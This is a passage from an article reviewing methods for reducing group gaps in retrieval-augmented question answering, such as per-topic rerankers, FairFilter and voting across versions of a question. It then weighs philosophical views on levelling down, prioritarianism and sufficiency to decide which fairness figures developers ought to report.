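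On RoMQA, the average gap fell by 51%, from 1.69 to 0.83 points, while accuracy went from 55.1% to 55.2%. The gap moved in the intended direction on eight of the nine topics. The largest change was on human rights, where the gap went from 3.56 points in favour of women to 1.04 in favour of men. On medicine, it widened slightly, from 0.46 to 0.58 points in favour of men. The system answered only 17.7% of the medical questions correctly, and its documents rarely led to a name, so there were few pairs to learn from.

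Accuracy rose on three topics and fell on six. The largest drop was 0.9 points, on Southeast Asia.

The method also worked on TREC, although every training pair came from RoMQA. The gap fell by 40%, from 1.56 to 0.94 points, and accuracy rose from 89.9% to 90.2%. With other components on RoMQA, the reductions were smaller but accuracy stayed about the same:

| Component replaced | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
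|---|---|---|
| Smaller reranker | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B as generator | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 70B as generator | 3.02 | 2.02 |

On RoMQA, the method made omissions fall more evenly on men and women on most topics, but it did not make them rarer. The only correct reply is "Both", yet the preferred document in each pair is the one that more often leads the generator to name one particular person. The system named only the man or only the woman on 18.5% of the questions before training and 18.6% afterwards. On TREC, that share fell from 6.4% to 5.7%.

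A single reranker for all nine topics failed to narrow the gap on RoMQA, even though each training pair still had the right direction for its topic. The gap rose slightly to 1.75 points, and accuracy was 55.5%. All five topics that had favoured women moved towards men, but so did three of the four that had already favoured men. The reranker had learned to shift answers towards men, which was the right correction for most topics but not all.

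Park and colleagues also trained separate rerankers that all pushed in that one direction. The gap on actors and filmmakers grew from 2.11 to 4.95 points, and the gap on the Netherlands from 1.94 to 5.18. With separate directions but no anchor, the average gap fell only to 1.42 points, because larger steps either lowered accuracy or widened the gap on most topics.

Needing a separate reranker for each topic is a practical limitation, because a deployed system would have to identify the topic of each question before ranking its documents, and the nine topics do not cover every question. Each topic adds only 2.6 million parameters, under 0.5% of the reranker, and one training run takes less than half an hour on a single graphics processor.

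### Changing the generator's behaviour

Self-debiasing changes how the generator picks its words. The generator processes each prompt twice, once as written and once with an added sentence that describes gender discrimination. In the final answer, it lowers the probability of words that the added sentence made more likely.

A general description of discrimination did not help in the tests by Park and colleagues. The gap grew slightly on both datasets, and accuracy fell by 0.2 and 0.5 points. Such a description doesn't indicate which of two candidates the system has been leaving out. Choosing the strength of the correction separately for each topic made almost no difference, with a gap of 1.70 points on RoMQA.

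FairFilter, the second method by Zhang and colleagues, uses the generator to check the documents before it answers. A first prompt asks whether each document could make the reply biased, and the system removes those that could. A second prompt asks whether any of the removed documents is essential to the answer, and the system puts those back. The method needs no training. These are the results for the three small models with Wikipedia as the source:

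| Model | Retriever | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Agreement before (%) | Agreement after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Contriever | 12.1 | 10.2 | 43.1 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | BM25 | 13.5 | 11.2 | 16.7 | 22.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Contriever | 16.6 | 16.6 | 35.6 | 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | BM25 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 32.0 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Contriever | 17.9 | 18.5 | 16.3 | 4.4 |
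| Llama 3 8B | BM25 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 15.4 | 3.6 |

For Llama 3.2 1B with Wikipedia documents, the filter sharply reduced agreement with stereotypes with one retriever and increased it with the other. In both cases, accuracy fell by about two points, to no more than the 11.2% the model scores without retrieval, so the filter removed all the accuracy the documents had added. Agreement was still above the 2.3% the model shows without retrieval. A model this small probably can't judge well whether a document is biased. The filter did better on web pages, where, with BM25, it cut agreement from 40.7% to 5.6% while accuracy fell from 16.9% to 14.2%.

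The filter barely affected Mistral 7B, whose accuracy did not change with either retriever. The model probably let nearly every document through.

Llama 3 8B was the clearest success. With the filter, the model was more accurate than without retrieval and agreed with fewer stereotypes, whichever retriever supplied the documents. On web pages with BM25, accuracy was 24.7%, and agreement with stereotypes fell from 15.2% to 4.3%. Part of the reason may be that a model can reject a stereotype without reading anything, so a filter can remove documents on the stereotype test without doing harm, as long as it keeps the ones that answer factual questions.

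Larger models gained less from the filter because most rarely agreed with stereotypes to begin with. GPT-4o mini was the exception, and when Contriever searched web pages, the filter raised the model's agreement with stereotypes from 22.6% to 25.6%.

### Voting across versions of a question

Another approach combines several answers without changing any component of the system. In *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025) write several versions of each medical question that differ only in the patient's race or gender. Four racial groups and three genders, including non-binary, allow up to 12 versions. The system answers each version separately, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

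With DeepSeek-R1-8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, voting raised accuracy from 18.7% to 22.9%, and the largest accuracy gap between patient groups fell from 13 to 7 points. Ji and colleagues also tried prompts that discourage reliance on the patient's identity. The best of these, which compared answers across identities, gave 21.3% accuracy and a 9-point gap.

These figures are hard to accept as evidence of a fairer medical system. The questions have four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but Llama 3 8B scored 7.9% before voting and 10.8% after. One likely reason is that the scoring failed to recognise many replies as one of the four options. If so, voting may have raised accuracy just by making it more likely that at least some replies were readable.

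Ji and colleagues do not explain why a gap of 7 points remains. If all versions of a question share one final answer, that answer is either right for every group or wrong for every group, so the gap should be zero.

The idea behind voting is sound, since a patient's race or gender should not affect the answer when it is medically irrelevant. But when it is relevant, as in questions about pregnancy, a shared answer may be wrong for some patients. Voting also takes up to 12 times as much computation.

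### Common features and untested cases

The methods that most reliably narrowed gaps started by measuring how the system treats each group. Gupta and colleagues put each group's error into the loss, Kim and colleagues chose a retriever by its effect on the answers, and Park and colleagues built their training pairs from the generator's replies. Self-debiasing and gender-balanced retrieval rely instead on a general idea of what fairness requires, and neither narrowed the gap on RoMQA. But gender-balanced retrieval on TREC and the filter with Llama 3 8B both worked without such a measurement, plausibly because they improved the documents that the generator read.

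All of the successes began with systems that had room to improve, and the retrieval methods addressed only some kinds of gap. Apart from the medical study, the tests on question answering measured selection gaps or agreement with stereotypes. They do not show how to close an accuracy gap caused by missing documents about one group, which reranking cannot fix because it only reorders documents already in the collection.

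Most of the methods also assume two groups, so helping one means moving away from the other. With three or more groups, a correction that helps one could hurt another that is also behind. Gupta and colleagues use a penalty that compares all 21 pairs of their seven groups, but they tested it only on classification. Kim and colleagues expect their training to extend to more groups and to several attributes at once, such as gender and politics, but they tested each attribute separately.

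The strongest results leave out people outside the gender binary. Park and colleagues took their gender labels from Wikidata and kept only "male" and "female" because the datasets have too few people with other labels. They note that none of their results therefore cover non-binary or transgender people. Ji and colleagues included non-binary patients, but only as a word in the question, and they mention retrieval errors for combinations such as Asian non-binary patients.

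Park and colleagues tested only in English, and none of these studies used a current frontier model. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model whose size is public, dates from 2024. The 33% reduction with Llama 3 70B suggests that reranking by topic also works with generators larger than the smallest ones. Testing it on a newer commercial model would be fairly simple, because the method needs only the model's replies, not its internal settings.

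## Is a wider gap unfair when every group gets better answers?

Developers cannot always narrow a gap without losing accuracy, so they have to decide how much the gap matters. Take two invented systems, A and C. A correctly answers 70% of the majority's questions and 65% of the minority's, while C correctly answers 80% and 68%. C is better for both groups, but its gap is 12 points instead of 5. Its gap is also wider as a ratio, since the minority's error rate is 17% higher than the majority's under A and 60% higher under C.

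A member of the minority could complain that C answers a third of their questions wrongly, or that it serves other people better. Only the second complaint is comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both kinds and mentions a dispute over whether the non-comparative kind concerns fairness or justice. The distinction matters because anyone who cares only about how well each group does has no reason to prefer A.

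### Closing a gap by lowering accuracy

Suppose the two systems each answer 10,000 questions, 9,000 from the majority and 1,000 from the minority. A developer could close C's gap by making it give wrong answers to some of the majority's questions.

| System | Right answers, majority | Right answers, minority | Average accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,300 | 650 | 69.5 | 5 |
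| C | 7,200 | 680 | 78.8 | 12 |
| C with the majority lowered to 68% | 6,120 | 680 | 68.0 | 0 |
| C with the minority raised to 80% | 7,200 | 800 | 80.0 | 0 |

A developer could close the gap by lowering the majority's accuracy, which loses 1,080 right answers and gives the minority no new ones, or by raising the minority's accuracy, which adds 120 right answers. A developer who published only the gap would report zero in both cases.

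Philosophers call the first of these changes levelling down. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, imagines a natural disaster that leaves the better-off as badly off as everyone else. If inequality is bad in itself, the disaster is in one way a change for the better, although it helps nobody. The levelling-down objection is that this is absurd, so inequality cannot be bad in itself. Parfit stresses that the objection has to be that nothing about the result is good. Calling levelling down wrong overall isn't enough, because most people who value equality also value well-being and would agree.

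In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell apply this objection to methods that make models fairer. They argue that many of these methods achieve equality by making groups worse off. One of their examples is cancer screening, where levelling down means missing more cancers among the patients the system serves best.

They also distinguish goods that people compete for from goods that they don't. Right answers are mostly the second kind, since giving one user a wrong answer does not free up a right one for somebody else. But a developer's time and money are limited, so work on the majority's questions can still take resources away from the minority's.

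### Equality as a value in itself

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that levelling down is an improvement in one respect. He thinks it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. This reasoning applies to many of the groups in question answering, since nobody chooses to grow up speaking a dialect that is rare in training text.

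In one of Temkin's diagrams, as with A and C, everyone is better off in the second situation but the gap between them is wider. He thinks the second situation seems beyond criticism because people assume that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He calls this assumption the Slogan and rejects it. He would count it as bad if the wicked fared better than saints, even if no one would be better off under a more just arrangement. Anyone who agrees accepts that a situation can be worse without being worse for anyone, and can say the same about C.

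Temkin does not claim that equality is all that matters, so he could still choose C. A simple way to weigh equality against accuracy is to score each system by its average accuracy minus k times its gap. A then scores 69.5 − 5k and C scores 78.8 − 12k, so A scores higher only if k is above 1.33. Someone who prefers A must therefore be willing to give up at least 1.33 points of average accuracy to reduce the gap by one point, or 0.93 points if the two groups count equally in the average. Parfit doubts that the relative importance of equality and well-being is ever this precise, but even a rough weighing favours C unless equality is given a great deal of weight.

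Parfit also describes people who object to unequal treatment rather than to inequality itself. They think a gap is unjust only if someone is responsible for it and could have avoided it, so they see nothing good in a disaster that makes everyone equally badly off. This position avoids the levelling-down objection, but it requires comparing C with a different system. Suppose the developer could have built a system D, at the same cost, that answers 78% of each group's questions correctly. D's average is 78.0, so a developer who ranks systems by average accuracy would choose C, whose average is 0.8 points higher. The minority would lose 10 points so that the majority could gain 2. This gives the minority a much stronger complaint than the existence of A does. If nobody could build D, for instance because the necessary documents do not exist, the minority would not have this complaint against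 the developer.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise that combines equality with a baseline for each group, below which that group's outcomes may not fall. If the baselines are C's current accuracies, the developer can't go back to A and can close the gap only by improving the minority's answers. If the baselines are A's accuracies, both systems pass, and a developer who has A and prefers the smaller gap has no reason to build C.

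### The worst-served group and the minimum standard

Many people who call themselves egalitarians mainly want to help those who are worst off. Temkin calls one version of this view prioritarianism: a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it, but the size of the gap doesn't matter in itself. A stricter version, which philosophers call maximin, ranks systems by how well the worst-off do. Both views favour C over A. Maximin also favours A over B, the system that answers 80% of the majority's questions and 60% of the minority's. But maximin sets no limit on the gap, so it would rank a system with accuracies of 99% and 69% above one with 80% and 68%.

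*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) points out that group averages can also hide the people who are worst off. If 90% of the users in one group get right answers 80% of the time and the other 10% get them 20% of the time, the group's average is 74%. If everyone in a second group gets right answers 70% of the time, a developer who maximises worst-group accuracy will work on the second group and ignore the first group's worst-off users. Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of individuals instead.

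Others hold that fairness depends on whether everyone has enough. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only 40 units exist. If each person got four units, all ten would die, while unequal shares could save eight. In question answering, how much accuracy is enough would depend on the use. If users need at least 67% accuracy, C is good enough for both groups and A for only one. If they need 60%, A, B and C are all good enough for both groups, and this view gives no reason to prefer A to B, although B answers the minority worse.

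Mittelstadt and colleagues favour minimum rates for every group as an alternative to equal rates. A minimum for the group's average can mislead, however. With a minimum of 70%, consider these two groups:

| Group | 95% of users get (%) | 5% of users get (%) | Group average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71 | 20 | 68.5 |
| Second | 69 | 95 | 70.3 |

The first group fails even though nearly all its members reach the minimum, and the second passes even though almost none do. Hertweck and colleagues therefore measure the share of each group's members who reach it.

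They also think equality can matter here even to someone who rejects it as an ideal. If 95% of all users have enough and the remaining 5% all belong to one group, the shortfall looks like a bias against that group. They first propose requiring the same share of every group to reach the minimum. They concede that a developer could satisfy this by levelling down, and that requiring, say, 90% of every group to reach the minimum would avoid the problem. They think people can reasonably disagree about which requirement to choose.

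All of these comparisons give every right answer the same value. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, prove that a tiny difference in rates can produce an arbitrarily large difference in consequences if the stakes are high enough. In one example, a college admits 80% of applicants from each of two groups, but admitted students from one group are 20 points less likely to finish, so that group has 16 fewer graduates per 100 applicants. Similarly, a three-point gap on questions about drug doses could matter more than C's 12-point gap on quiz questions.

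### When people compete with the answers

A more accurate system can leave some users worse off if it helps their competitors more. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call a good positional when its value to its owner depends on how much of it the owner has compared with others. In an abstract that Brighouse posted in *More on Positional Goods* (2004), they argue that levelling down such goods may improve the absolute position of some of the worse off.

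Suppose a majority user and a minority user apply for the same job, and each asks the system one question to prepare. Whoever gets the right answer gets the job, and a coin toss decides if both are right or both are wrong. If their chances of a right answer are M and m, and these are independent, the minority applicant's chance of getting the job is

m(1 − M) + ½[mM + (1 − m)(1 − M)] = ½ − (M − m)/2

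The result depends only on the gap in accuracy. The minority applicant's chance is 47.5% if both applicants use A and 44% if both use C, even though C gives that applicant better answers. Lowering the majority's accuracy under C to 68% would raise the minority applicant's chance to 50%, so levelling down would help that applicant here.

Kotzee (2013), in *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*, objects that Brighouse and Swift, whose main example is education, overlook its other benefits. The same objection applies to answers. Let v be the value of a right answer for its own sake and w the value of the job. In a move from A to C, the minority applicant gains 0.03v and loses 0.035w, so the applicant is worse off only if w is more than about 0.86 times v. For a job or an exam, w may be many times larger than v. For someone who asks about a drug dose, w is zero because they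 are not competing with anybody.

This makes competition the best argument for A, but it applies only when members of the two groups use the system to compete with each other. It therefore suits gaps between speakers of different dialects better than gaps between the people or places that questions are about. Levelling down would also give the majority worse answers to questions that have nothing to do with competition.

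### Equal accuracy and equal improvement

The two standards that Dehghan and McDonald set, equal accuracy for every group and an equal improvement from retrieval, can conflict. For two groups,

gap after = gap before + (majority's gain − minority's gain)

Equal gains therefore preserve the existing gap, which closes only if the minority gains more. A system can meet both standards only if the groups started with equal accuracy. The next table shows three invented systems built on a language model that, without retrieval, correctly answers 60% of the majority's questions and 45% of the minority's.

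| With retrieval | Majority (%) | Minority (%) | Gains (points) | Equal accuracy | Equal improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 75 | 60 | 15 and 15 | no | yes |
| Second system | 70 | 70 | 10 and 25 | yes | no |
| Third system | 50 | 35 | −10 and −10 | no | yes |

The third system meets the standard of equal improvement by making everyone's answers worse. A system could also meet a standard of equal accuracy by lowering its scores, since 40% for both groups would be enough.

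In one of Dehghan and McDonald's tests, where Gemma wrote titles for geography articles, BM25 cut the range between popularity groups from 24.8 to 13.9 points, but the groups' gains differed by up to 36.7 points. The group that gained most must therefore have gone from at least 22.8 points behind the group that gained least to at least 11.9 points ahead of it. Retrieval narrowed the range partly by reversing the order of these two groups, which neither standard would reveal.

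Equal improvement is hard to defend as a goal when one group starts behind, because it counts catching up as unfair. Dehghan and McDonald themselves observe that groups with low initial accuracy have more room to improve. Equal improvement makes more sense as a check on a particular component. A company that supplies only the retriever is responsible for anything it adds to the gap, but not for the gap the language model already had. Replacing A with C fails that check, since the majority gains 10 points and the minority 3.

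### When the gap is in who is named

Selection gaps raise a different issue, because the groups are candidates for the answer rather than the people who receive it. When a system names only one scientist, that scientist gets attention that another could have had. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions for which a man and a woman are equally relevant, and names the man 700 times and the woman 300 times. Naming each 500 times would give women 200 more mentions and men 200 fewer. If either name is correct, the people asking lose nothing from the change.

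Equal selection gives women the mentions that men lose, so it isn't levelling down, and the case for it is stronger here than the case for equal accuracy at C's expense. It still depends on the candidates having equal claims to be named, and a woman who is not a correct answer has no such claim. When being named is a harm, as in the BBQ questions about who uses drugs, the group that the system names more often has the complaint.

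Parfit notes that fairness may require a lottery when a good cannot be divided. A system could likewise choose at random between two equally relevant people. If it instead always names the man on some topics and the woman on others, the gaps can cancel out in the totals, but the people it passes over never had a chance of being named. Castro and Loi make a related argument about accurate predictions in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that the philosopher John Broome's principle of fairness requires equal chances for actual individuals, which equal group averages do not guarantee.

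Competition between candidates also weakens when the system can reply "Both". The next table shows two invented systems that answer 1,000 questions each.

| | Only the man | Only the woman | Both | Men named | Women named | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 240 | 200 | 560 | 800 | 760 | 4 |
| Second system | 120 | 60 | 820 | 940 | 880 | 6 |

The second system names both men and women more often, but the gap between them is wider, so choosing between the two systems is similar to choosing between A and C. If attention is limited, the women may still be worse off under the second system, because their share of all mentions falls from 48.7% to 48.4%.

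### Which figures to report

The views differ in what they would have a developer publish.

| What matters | Choice between A and C | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|
| Equality in itself | C, unless equality has a very high weight | Accuracy gap and average accuracy |
| Fair treatment by the developer | Depends on what else the developer could have built | Accuracy gap, beside that of the best available alternative |
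| The worst-served | C | Worst-group accuracy and the accuracy for the worst-served 5% of users |
| A minimum for everyone | C, or no preference | Share of each group's users who reach the minimum |
| Competition between users | A, if winning matters enough | Accuracy gap on questions that people use to compete |
| Equal gains from a change | A | Each group's accuracy before and after the change |
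| Fair chances of being named | Does not apply | Selection gap for each topic, and how often the system names each group at all |

Publishing each group's accuracy and number of questions would provide much of the information in this table. Readers could use those figures to calculate the gap, the average and the worst-group accuracy. A 12-point gap reported alone could mean accuracies of 80% and 68%, or 32% and 20%. Figures for individual users are harder to get because they require several questions from each person, and most test sets in this literature consist of separate questions with no record of who asked them.
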